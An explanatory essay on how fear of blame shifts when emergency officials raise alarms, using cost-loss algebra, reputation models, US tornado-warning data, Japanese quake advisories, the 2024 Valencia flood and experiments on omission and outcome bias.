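# Blame for False Alarms and Missed Warnings in Emergency Decisions

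## What are false alarms and missed warnings, and who is blamed for them?

In emergency management, a false alarm is a warning or protective action followed by no disaster, or by one much milder than people feared. A missed warning is a disaster that strikes after the people responsible for warning the public gave no adequate warning or said not to worry. Health ministers, volcanologists, mayors and, more recently, the heads of AI companies risk both errors because they have to act before anyone knows how a threat will turn out. They can be personally blamed for either error, though other people suffer most of the harm from a bad decision, so an official who fears blame may choose differently from one who thinks only of the public.

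Suppose forecasters tell the head of a regional emergency service that a river has a 10% chance of flooding a town overnight. She can evacuate the town or let people stay at home, and whichever she chooses, the town may or may not flood.

| | The river floods the town | The river stays in its banks |
|---|---|---|
| She raises the alarm | Hit: most people are already on higher ground | False alarm: a lost night with nothing to show for it |
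| She does not | Missed warning: the water reaches people in their homes | All clear: few people ever learn that she had a choice |

The US National Weather Service grades its tornado forecasters on the same four boxes, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force, so a forecaster is marked down for a false alarm even if a tornado struck a mile outside the boundary. When the researchers asked members of the public what a false alarm was, the answers varied widely. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common respondents there thought false alarms were, though it did predict how they responded to warnings. An official's reputation for false alarms may therefore have little to do with her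 record.

### Why a sound decision can end as a false alarm

Suppose the official hears the same 10% forecast on a hundred evenings and orders an evacuation each time. If the forecasters' probabilities are exactly right, the river will flood the town on about ten of those nights. The other ninety or so evacuations will be false alarms, even though nobody made a mistake.

Whether 10% is a sensible threshold for acting depends on what the precaution costs and what it saves. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this by putting prices on Aesop's fable. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. If each cry has a 10% chance of a wolf, responding to 100 cries costs $6,000, and ignoring them all costs the same, from ten expected attacks. At any higher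 chance, responding is cheaper, so the boy should cry wolf and the villagers should expect as many as nine in ten cries to be false alarms, though in the fable they gave up after two or three.

If an official warns whenever the chance of disaster is 10% or more, up to 90% of the warnings can be false alarms. The share is lower if some warnings are issued when the chance is 50% or 90%, because those come true more often. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, where every probability from zero to certainty is equally common, only 45% of warnings issued at a 10% threshold are false alarms. But confident forecasts of rare disasters are scarce, and the fewer there are, the closer the share of false alarms gets to 90%.

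Working systems do have rates like these. Trainor and colleagues cite figures showing that 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. Japan accepts a far higher rate. Since December 2022, its government has had a procedure for issuing an advisory when an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes in or near the ocean trenches off the country's northern coast, because a much larger one occasionally follows. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the chance of a larger earthquake following at about 1% in *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025). The usual chance is 0.1%, according to *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), a Nippon.com article.

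The first advisory went out in December 2025, and AP (2026) reported that no major quake followed. The second, on April 20, 2026, covered 182 municipalities. Officials lifted it a week later, and one of them reminded the public that a major earthquake could still happen (Jiji Press, *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*, 2026). If the 1% figure is right, the government would have to issue about seventy advisories to have a 50% chance that a major quake would follow at least one of them.

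The argument for issuing them anyway is that the possible loss is large and the precautions are easy to take. Japan's Cabinet Office estimates that a magnitude 9 earthquake there could kill about 199,000 people in the worst case. It asks residents to keep an emergency bag and comfortable shoes within reach for a week, be ready to run, and otherwise carry on as normal. An advisory that passes without a large earthquake is a false alarm by the definition above, but the term describes only the outcome, not whether officials were wrong to issue the advisory.

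### What blame consists of and whom it reaches

A minister can dismiss an official, a parliament can open an inquiry, a prosecutor can bring charges, the bereaved can sue, voters can elect someone else, and newspapers can ridicule the decision. The risks differ by role. A scientific adviser can lose a professional reputation and, in some countries, face a criminal trial. The head of an agency can lose the post and usually has to make the public apology. Elected politicians fear losing the next election. A company executive answers to a board and investors, and risks lawsuits from customers.

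The flood that hit the Spanish region of Valencia on October 29, 2024 killed more than 220 people. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones only after eight in the evening, when water had already overrun many towns. Within weeks the regional president, Carlos Mazón, removed Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her senior emergencies official. In October 2026, an investigating judge wrote of "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). The judge made this finding during an investigation, and it is not a conviction.

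Mazón has since left office too. He still sits in the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, describes him as a sort of "potential suspect" in the case and reports that the investigation has contradicted his account. Pitarch (2026), in *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana*, reports that in his first submission to the judge, Mazón accepted a role in handling the emergency only from eight in the evening, and even then only hypothetically. He argued that this role had no causal link to the 41 deaths that came later. Much of the dispute therefore concerns who was in charge and from what hour. A courtroom argument about causation may never address the separate question of whether anyone set the alarm threshold in the wrong place.

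Blame also reaches people who did not make the decision. During the 2014 Ebola scare in the United States, Republicans blamed President Obama and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for doing too little to contain the disease, and Democrats blamed Republicans for having cut the agency's budget. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Republicans in Congress blamed the Federal Bureau of Investigation for failing to act on information it held about the bombers. The LSE USAPP blog's *In the wake of public crises* (2014) describes both episodes and argues that the motives are mainly political, with accusers more interested in making opponents look bad than in fixing anything. If that is right, good decisions alone cannot protect an official from blame, because accusations depend partly on who gains from making them.

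### Decision, explanation and execution

People angry about a warning may object to the decision, the explanation or the execution. If they object to the decision, they think officials should or should not have raised the alarm, given what they knew. If they object to the explanation, it's because officials left them unsure how likely the danger was or what to do about it. If they object to the execution, it's because a message went out late or to the wrong places, or because a machine broke. A useful way to tell which objection someone is making is to ask what the official would have had to change to avoid it.

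Japan's megaquake advisory of August 2024 is a fairly clear example of a badly explained warning. It covered the southern half of the Pacific coast, which faces the Nankai Trough, and led to panic buying of emergency food, cancelled events and closed businesses. ABC7's *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor* (2025) attributes this reaction to the warning's ambiguity. A clearer message about the same level of risk might have avoided much of it. ABC7 considered the December 2025 advisory for the northern coast more careful, and the Cabinet Office's leaflet for that coast explains how likely a megaquake is, how long the advisory lasts and whether to leave home (no).

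The false alarm on October 16, 2026 was a failure of execution. At about 12:40 p.m. the Japan Meteorological Agency's early warning system announced a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and warned of violent shaking from northern to central Japan. The agency cancelled the warning eight minutes later. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 in Kamchatka, Russia, and the strongest shaking recorded in Japan was an intensity of 1 on a scale that runs to 7. The alert disrupted trains, and the agency apologised the same day, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). Online, some people asked for a proper account of the cause and others called the alert a nuisance. According to Kim's *열도 붕괴 수준* (2026), one person wanted the agency to cancel silently next time, because the cancellation had also gone out as an emergency alert.

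The false alert came from two separate malfunctions, not from someone misjudging the odds. The system estimates an earthquake's size from its first tremors and issues a warning once the predicted shaking passes a set level. *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*, published by News On Japan, reports that the agency had traced and repaired both malfunctions by November 17. That was the right response to this complaint. If the agency's leaders had taken the anger as a demand for fewer warnings and raised the level of shaking that triggers one, they would have made the next real earthquake more dangerous and left the malfunctions unrepaired.

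The Valencia case is harder to classify. Officials decided when to send the alert, but how quickly they could agree on its text and send it was a matter of execution, and the public experienced both as the same late message.

### How the result colours the judgement

Even someone who keeps those complaints separate has to judge the decision after the event, and several habits of mind make that harder.

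Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. If the official evacuates a hospital and two patients die in the ambulances, a person with this bias blames her more than if she had left the patients in place and two had drowned.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. For example, the mayors of two towns on the same river might both decide against evacuating after forecasts give each town a 10% chance of flooding. If only one town floods, its mayor may be the only one to face an inquiry, even though both made the same choice with the same information.

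Hindsight bias makes people see an event as more predictable than it was once it has happened. In March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan, followed about two days later by the magnitude 9.0 earthquake. By the Cabinet Office's figure, about 99 in 100 earthquakes like the first are not followed by anything comparable to the second, but in hindsight the first seems an obvious signal. The same bias can hurt an official who did raise the alarm, since after a quiet week it may seem obvious that nothing was going to happen.

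A precaution that prevents a disaster can look needless, because nobody sees the harm it prevented. This is called the preparedness paradox. If a quarantine stops an epidemic, for example, people can mistake what the table calls a hit for a false alarm. Evacuating a town, by contrast, does not stop a flood, so if the flood comes, everybody can see that the official was right.

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a version of this the prophet's paradox. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. His plainest example is the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer. The predicted disaster never came, partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. A critic of his work had cited its absence as evidence that the warnings were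 exaggerated.

Officials can also use the paradox as an excuse. When a disaster they feared doesn't happen, they can say their precautions prevented it, and sometimes that is false. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent many billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the new year. When little broke, some people concluded that the spending had prevented failures, and others that it had been wasted. The outcome is consistent with both explanations, so telling which is right takes separate evidence, such as what happened in places that took few precautions.

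Tabarrok concludes that politicians are rewarded for dealing with emergencies, not for avoiding them. He cites the British public inquiry into Covid-19, which found that planning before the pandemic had focused on coping with a disease's impact rather than stopping its spread. The finding fits his account, but planners could have had other reasons for this focus, such as believing that a pandemic could not be stopped.

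In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argues more generally that politicians want above all to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily to claim credit for popular ones. He attributes this to voters' "negativity bias", which makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians who understand this will keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass them to someone else, find a scapegoat, or support whichever position is already winning.

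Weaver was writing about public policy in general, where a legislator can often shelve an awkward bill and hear no more of it. The official with the 10% forecast can't shelve her decision, because waiting until morning is in effect choosing not to warn. She can still pass the decision up to a minister, or wait until the next county has sounded its sirens and then sound hers. Weaver's argument gives her a reason to do either, but we can't predict from it whether fear of blame will make her warn too soon or too late. That depends on which of the two bad outcomes in the table would hurt her more and how likely she thinks each one is.

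## How can blame move the point at which an official raises the alarm?

An official who wants the best result for the town and one who wants the least trouble for herself can read the same forecast but raise the alarm at different probabilities. We can calculate the difference with a little algebra.

### The threshold that suits the public

Let C be the cost of evacuating the town and L the cost of a flood that catches people at home, counting deaths as well as damage. If an evacuation prevents the whole loss, the town pays C each time the official orders one, whether or not the river rises. If she lets people stay, the town pays L with probability p, which averages out at pL. Evacuating is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or

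p > C/L.

This fraction is the cost-loss ratio. If an evacuation costs $1 million and the flood would cost $100 million, the ratio is 1%, and the official should evacuate whenever the probability of a flood is above 1%.

Most precautions save only part of what is at risk. An evacuation, for example, doesn't stop houses from flooding. If it prevents a share e of the loss, the town's expected cost is C + p(1−e)L with an alarm and pL without one, so an alarm is worthwhile when p > C/(eL). An evacuation that prevents half the loss raises the threshold from 1% to 2%, and one that prevents less than a hundredth of it isn't worth ordering even if the flood is certain. The simplest approach is to count in L only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which makes the threshold C/L again. Putting figures on C and L is hard when lives are at stake, though researchers have tried it for places such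 as L'Aquila, the Italian city where an earthquake struck in 2009.

People may also ignore the order, a possibility Roulston and Smith added to their model of the boy who cried wolf. If a fixed share of people obey every warning, the threshold stays at C/L, because those who stay at home neither pay for the evacuation nor benefit from it. The best threshold changes if false alarms make people stop obeying. In the simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so 60% of the public obeys warnings issued at 60%. If precautions also cost very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time.

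So an official may have a public-spirited reason to wait until the forecast probability is well above C/L. That reason is weaker for rare disasters. Roulston and Smith found that when confident forecasts are scarce and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%. People this intolerant respond only to near-certain forecasts, and there are hardly any of those.

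### The threshold that suits the official

Now count only what the official herself stands to lose: F if people blame her for a false alarm, and M if they blame her for a missed warning. Assume for the moment that a hit or an all clear costs her nothing. If she raises the alarm, there is a probability of 1−p that no flood comes, so her expected blame is (1−p)F. If she stays quiet, it is pM. She does better by raising the alarm when (1−p)F is less than pM, or

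p > F/(F+M).

If F is 3 and M is 7, her threshold is 30%, while the town's is still 1%. When the chance of flooding is between those two figures, she waits even though the town would want her to act. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs the town $20 million on average and evacuating costs it $1 million. But she would lose 2.4 on average by ordering an evacuation (an 80% chance of losing 3) and only 1.4 by staying quiet (a 20% chance of losing 7). She stays quiet even though a missed warning would hurt her more than twice as much as a false alarm, because a false alarm is four times as likely.

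If a missed disaster would end an official's career and a false alarm would only embarrass her, M is larger than F. Her threshold is then below 50%, but it could still be higher than the town's, making her not cautious enough, or lower, making her too cautious. A false alarm wastes C, the price of an evacuation. A missed warning costs the town L but saves it C, for a net cost of L−C. The two thresholds are therefore equal when M/F = (L−C)/C, which in this example means that a missed warning must hurt her 99 times as much as a false alarm.

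| F | M | Official's threshold | Compared with the town's 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Much too late |
| 3 | 7 | 30% | Too late |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | The same |
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% | Too early |

In the last row, a missed warning would ruin the official. She orders an evacuation at a 0.5% chance of flooding because her expected blame is about 5 if she stays silent and about 1 if she raises the alarm. Over 200 such nights, the town can expect to spend $200 million on evacuations to avoid $100 million in losses from a single flood.

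Since the right multiple depends on the hazard, the same official can be too slow about one danger and too hasty about another. Suppose F is 1 and M is 9, so that her threshold is 10% for every hazard. She will act too late on the flood. If she also decides when to close a factory over a suspected gas leak, and the cost-loss ratio for closing it is 20%, she will close it too early. A campaign to make officials generally quicker or slower to act would improve one of these decisions and worsen the other.

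F and M also depend on how likely blame is. A punishment of 100 that follows one in ten missed warnings counts as 10. If nobody is held to account after a disaster, M could be close to zero.

Few officials think only about blame. If the official adds the town's costs to her own, measuring both in money, she acts when p exceeds (C+F)/(L+F+M). With the first set of figures, in millions of dollars, her threshold is 4/110, or 3.6%, fairly close to the town's. If the blame for both errors becomes ten times heavier, her threshold rises to 31/200, or 15.5%. So heavier blame can move a conscientious official's threshold further from the one that serves the public interest, even when the ratio between the two kinds of blame stays the same.

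### When a successful alarm looks needless

All of this assumes that people recognise a hit when they see one. Because of the preparedness paradox, they may not. Let v be the probability that people take a successful alarm for a false one. An official who acts now pays F in two situations: when there was no real threat, which has probability 1−p, and when there was one but nobody believes it, which has probability pv. She raises the alarm when (1−p)F + pvF is less than pM, which rearranges to

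p > F/(M + F(1−v)).

If F is 3 and M is 7, her threshold rises from 30% when v is zero to 35% when v is a half and 43% when v is 1. When v is 1, she is certain to incur F if she acts, just as the town is certain to incur C if it evacuates. Her threshold is then F/M, which has the same form as C/L. If F were as large as M in that case, blame would give her no reason to act unless she was certain.

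The paradox hardly affects an official who dreads a missed warning. If F is 1 and M is 999, her threshold stays at about 0.1% whatever v is. The paradox therefore mainly affects officials who already have much to fear from a false alarm.

The value of v also depends on the precaution. It is close to zero for a flood evacuation but can be high for a quarantine. The opposite mistake, crediting a needless precaution with preventing a disaster, helps the official. If half of all false alarms are mistaken for successes, and people recognise every real success, the expected blame for a false alarm drops from 3 to 1.5 and her threshold drops from 30% to about 18%.

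### Experts who want to look competent

F and M have been fixed penalties so far. Economists have also modelled experts who worry about how each decision will affect other people's view of their ability. This worry is relevant to scientific advisers, whose main asset is a reputation for good judgement.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an employer who can't tell able experts from poor ones, and an expert who wants the employer to think well of her. Prat finds that the employer can end up worse off by watching what the expert does. His numerical example is abstract, but we can restate it in terms of hazards. Danger and safety are equally likely, and half of all experts are able. A poor expert's private reading is no better than a coin toss. An able expert always recognises danger, but in safe conditions her reading is also no better than a coin toss. Overall, experts who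 act on their readings are right five times in eight.

Suppose the experts do that, and the employer sees both the recommendation and what happened. If an expert announces danger and it arrives, the employer's estimate of the chance that she is able rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she announces safety and danger arrives, the estimate falls to zero, because an able expert would have foreseen it. If no danger arrives, the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever she announced. Announcing danger can therefore help her reputation and never hurts it, so every expert is tempted to announce danger regardless of her reading. If they all announce danger every time, they are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

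If the employer could see only whether the expert was right, and not what she recommended, the estimate would be 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The expert would then do best by following her reading.

If able experts were instead especially good at recognising safety, every expert would announce safety, whatever the reading. Wanting to look competent can therefore cause too many alarms or too few, depending on which finding people associate with skill. This happens only if able experts are much better at recognising one condition than the other. In the original example, they mistake safety for danger half the time. If they did so at most a quarter of the time, it would again be in every expert's interest to follow the reading.

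Nobody can keep an evacuation secret, so Prat's argument for concealment applies better to the advice behind a public alarm than to the alarm itself. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Delaying disclosure makes sense in Prat's model because only the fear of being proved wrong deters experts from conforming, and nobody can prove them wrong until the results are known. After a quarantine the results may never be clear, so an adviser is freer to recommend whatever looks clever.

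Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency* that letting people see the results of an expert's decisions can make those decisions worse for the public when one error is much more harmful than the other. In earlier models, it could only improve them. An expert who knows that people will see the results has more reason to choose whatever is most likely to prove right, which may be a bad choice for the public.

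In an invented example, everyone believes a flood has a 60% chance of happening, and the expert has a private reading that is correct three times in four. If the reading is "no flood", the chance drops to 33%. An expert who stayed silent would then probably turn out to be right, but the town should still evacuate because its threshold for doing so is a 1% chance of flooding.

Suppose a town's expert advises whether to evacuate before a possible flood. When people can see only her recommendation, she protects herself by advising what they already expect, which is to evacuate. She is right 60% of the time, and each evacuation costs the town $1 million. When people can also see the results, she follows her reading and is right 75% of the time. But her reading is "no flood" 45% of the time, and each time she lets people stay, there is a one in three chance that the town loses $100 million. The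 town's average cost rises from $1 million to more than $15 million, even though her advice is right more often.

People who judge an expert only by whether she was right in effect set F equal to M, so her threshold is 50% however terrible the flood would be. She will then almost never warn of a rare disaster. If the chance of a flood starts at 5%, an alarming reading from an expert who is right nine times in ten raises it only to about 32%, which is still below her threshold. Fox and Van Weelden also find that when people start with a strong enough expectation, it is never best for them to observe both the decision and its results. People will see both after a flood warning, so it is probably more practical for them to weigh each error by the harm it does when they judge her.

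Courts can also distort decisions because they must rely on verifiable evidence. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, 2023) models people who avoid risky but worthwhile decisions for fear of being sued. Only part of what they know is verifiable, and the prospect of a trial discourages them from using the rest. For instance, an official might hesitate to evacuate a hospital on a veteran engineer's hunch if the river gauges look normal and a court would see only the gauges. In this model, better verifiable information can make matters worse, while better unverifiable information always helps.

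*Endogenous Vindication* (2025), a paper about experts' reputations, cites a model by Camara and Dupuis (2023) in which an expert escapes judgement altogether by recommending inaction. This could work for a proposed bridge, since nobody finds out how an unbuilt bridge would have performed. It works badly for an official deciding whether to warn of a flood, because people will see whether the flood comes even if she says nothing.

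### Evidence from tornado warnings

Officials may have reasons other than protecting themselves for setting a high threshold. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that when an algorithm makes one kind of error more often than another, the imbalance can be justified if the errors differ in how much harm they do or how hard they are to avoid, but is suspicious if there is no such reason. To apply that test to officials, we'd need to know their thresholds, which they seldom publish.

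Researchers can sometimes infer that a threshold has moved. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined US tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found an abrupt change after 2011.

| Year | Warning before the tornado | Warning only after it had begun | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
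| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

When forecasters did warn in advance, they gave people an average of 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011. False alarms also made up a smaller share of warnings in the later period.

Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory to separate forecasters' skill from their threshold for warning. In this model, each storm has a score for how strongly the evidence points to a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold score at which to warn. Skill is the distance between the groups' averages. After 2011, skill stayed about the same and the threshold rose. If forecasters had become less skilled instead, we would expect more misses without any fall in false alarms. In the late 1990s the threshold had fallen, and forecasters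 caught many more tornadoes with only a small increase in false alarms. Around the thresholds used from 2008 to 2011, cutting the false alarm share by one percentage point meant reducing the share of tornadoes detected by about two percentage points.

The method requires knowing how often forecasters considered a warning and correctly decided against it, which nobody records. In an earlier study, Brooks had estimated this by assuming that one in ten difficult cases produces a tornado. Glahn (2005), of the National Weather Service, objected that forecasters' idea of a difficult case might have changed over the years, which could look like a change in the warning threshold. Brooks and Correia kept the assumption but also calculated successful warnings as a share of all occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, which doesn't depend on it. That share also stayed roughly constant, so their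 interpretation of the change after 2011 looks fairly secure.

The reason the threshold rose is less certain. Brooks and Correia connect the rise to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Their best evidence is that severe thunderstorm warnings, which did not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012. Differences in tornado strength account for less than a tenth of the fall in advance detections.

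But the default length of a tornado warning also dropped in 2012, from 45 minutes to 30. A shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado arrives, so this change alone would have reduced advance detections and lead times. Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold the more important cause, though they don't estimate how much each contributed. They infer the new emphasis on false alarms largely from the pattern of warnings, not from instructions to forecasters. Managers may have feared criticism, or they may have worried, like Roulston and Smith, that people had stopped listening, and the data are consistent with either motive.

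It is also not clear that the change did much harm. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak, and Brooks and Correia cite research suggesting that longer lead times reduce deaths up to about 15 minutes but help little beyond that. They know of no work estimating the costs of false alarms and misses, and without it we can't say whether the threshold moved towards C/L or away from it.

### How people value alarms when nobody is to blame

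A laboratory experiment gives a rough idea of where people set their thresholds when they have no job or reputation to protect. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people, mostly students, $25 each and a chance to pay $5 for protection against losing $20 if a black ball came up. The cost-loss ratio was therefore 25%. When the chance of a black ball was 10%, 13% of participants paid for protection, and when it was 30%, 70% did. On the whole, participants started paying at about the right point, though 29% did so when the chance was 15% or less.

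Participants did worse at valuing an imperfect alarm. They could bid for a hint about the ball's colour, knowing how often it would give a false alarm or miss a black ball. False alarms matter more when black balls are rare, because there are more safe draws that could set one off. The experimenters used a formula to calculate what a hint was worth. With a 10% chance of a black ball, each extra percentage point on the false alarm rate should lower a bid by 4.5 cents, and each extra point on the miss rate by 1.5 cents. With a 50% chance, the reductions should be 2.5 cents for false alarms and 7.5 cents for misses. Participants instead lowered their bids by about the same amount for both errors, whatever the chance of a black ball. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by about 60 cents on average for hints that gave false alarms but never missed a black ball.

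Ugarov and colleagues think many participants failed to distinguish false alarms from missed warnings. When a hint could give false alarms but never miss a threat, "white" meant there was no danger, yet 28% of participants who saw it still bought protection, compared with 5% when the hint was always truthful. When asked to explain their choices, about a third said they had considered whether any sources were unreliable or how many were.

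Nobody in the experiment judged anyone else, so applying its results to blame is partly guesswork. If voters also count an official's errors without distinguishing between the two kinds, F and M will be about equal, and her threshold will be close to 50%. Ugarov and colleagues leave for future research the possibility that people might willingly choose an oversensitive alarm, then start ignoring it after a year. They mention the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. A technician said the rig's general safety alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning.

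## Which error do people blame more?

The flood example used illustrative penalties for the official of 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed warning, but real figures are hard to find. Psychologists have studied the question indirectly, by measuring whether people mind harm from action more than harm from inaction, and how much a bad outcome changes their judgment of a decision. None of the classic experiments asked people to judge the same official for both errors, and the large replications of the 2020s reused the same stories. Together, the results suggest that a missed warning usually attracts more blame in total, because it does more harm, but that a false alarm attracts more blame relative to the harm it does.

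### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most answers were well below 9 in 10,000, according to Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994). These reluctant participants gave an average answer of about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

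The average reluctant participant, then, gave a death from the vaccine about as much weight as two deaths from the flu. If the official in the flood example gave double weight to the harm from acting, her threshold would rise from 1% to 2%, still far below the 30% or 50% that badly proportioned blame can produce. But someone who would accept no risk from the vaccine would presumably never evacuate a hospital if the journey might kill a patient.

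The reluctance shrank sharply when the experimenters said the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would otherwise have killed. So part of the objection to acting seems to be that it creates new victims. Baron and Ritov mention a similar objection from a real debate about seeding hurricanes with chemicals to weaken them. Opponents said governments shouldn't do it even if it reduced the total harm, because a seeded hurricane would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible for them.

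In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, participants became even more reluctant when they knew that information was missing. They were told that there was a "risk group" for death from the vaccine but that no test could show who belonged to it, although the overall risk was the same. An official acting on a 10% forecast is in a similar position, since her critics can always name something she might have found out first.

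Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether these studies had found a general bias. Some people hold fixed beliefs about vaccines, and participants had to balance two tiny probabilities, which is an odd task. A simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would avoid it. Critics also suspected the bias might disappear if each participant saw only one version of a story and couldn't compare an act with an omission.

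In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested that suspicion with stories unrelated to vaccines. In one, a tennis player called John wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. Either John recommends a salad dressing to which the opponent is allergic, or the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. When an earlier team showed 33 people both endings, 10 thought the recommendation was worse and the other 23 saw no difference. Jamison and colleagues gave 313 people one ending each. Those who read about an act rated it more immoral than those who read about an omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person judging the act would be harsher than one judging the omission about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias.

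Participants also saw the act as more deliberate and more clearly the cause of the harm, and those who did tended to judge it more severely. This matters for an official because if she gives no warning and people drown in their homes, the direct cause is the river, but a patient who dies in an ambulance was there on her orders.

A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found almost the same figure, 0.45, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for blame and moral judgements than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman also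 reported that results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. A few studies found no bias or the opposite bias. Omission bias is probably real and moderate on average, but we can't assume that it applies to every kind of decision.

Acting may increase credit as well as blame. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended the year with the same profit or loss, one after switching shares and the other after keeping them. When the other choice would have turned out better, 68% thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel less bad. When the other choice would have turned out worse, 55% to 58% thought the one who had switched would feel better, but a majority that small could be due to chance. If officials get extra credit for a successful alarm, they would be more willing to raise one. In the flood example, a hit worth 5 to the official would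 lower her threshold from 30% to 20%.

### Whether a duty to protect removes the bias

Unlike John, who had no responsibility for his opponent's health, an emergency official has a duty to protect the public. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments on whether such roles affect moral judgments. They varied whether the person doing harm was, for example, the victim's friend or a stranger, or the victim's superior or equal. Participants judged both a harmful act, such as lying, and an equivalent omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth.

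People judged the act more harshly than the omission overall, but the gap was smaller when the role carried more responsibility. In those cases, they seemed to focus more on what happened to the victim than on whether someone had broken a prohibition. This is evidence that a duty weakens omission bias, but not that it reverses it.

Later evidence for Haidt and Baron's account is mixed. In the early version of the meta-analysis, omission bias was stronger in one statistical model when nobody had a clear responsibility for the victim, but there was no significant difference in another. Whether the two people knew each other made no significant difference in either model, which counts against the part of their account about friends and strangers. The published meta-analysis found some indication that responsibility matters but included too few studies to settle the question.

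An official can also lose the protection of omission bias by publicly reassuring people. Baron and Ritov describe an experiment in which people showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action. Telling a town on television that it is safe is an action, so people may judge an official who does this before a flood less leniently than one who stays silent.

### Judging a decision by its result

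In one case from the first experiment in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had stopped him working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

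The odds were the same in both versions, and the students had all the relevant information that the physician had. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. The true effect may have been larger, because each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 if the patient lived and 0.45 if he died, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77. These effects are large, about twice the size of omission bias, but they come from a single story and may not extend to every kind of judgement. For example, *Replication of Gino, Shu,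 and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a finding that bad luck makes a decision look less ethical.

The participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision, but most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought they should. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Even those 44 rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived. So people judge decisions by their results partly because they think they should, which makes it harder to persuade them to stop.

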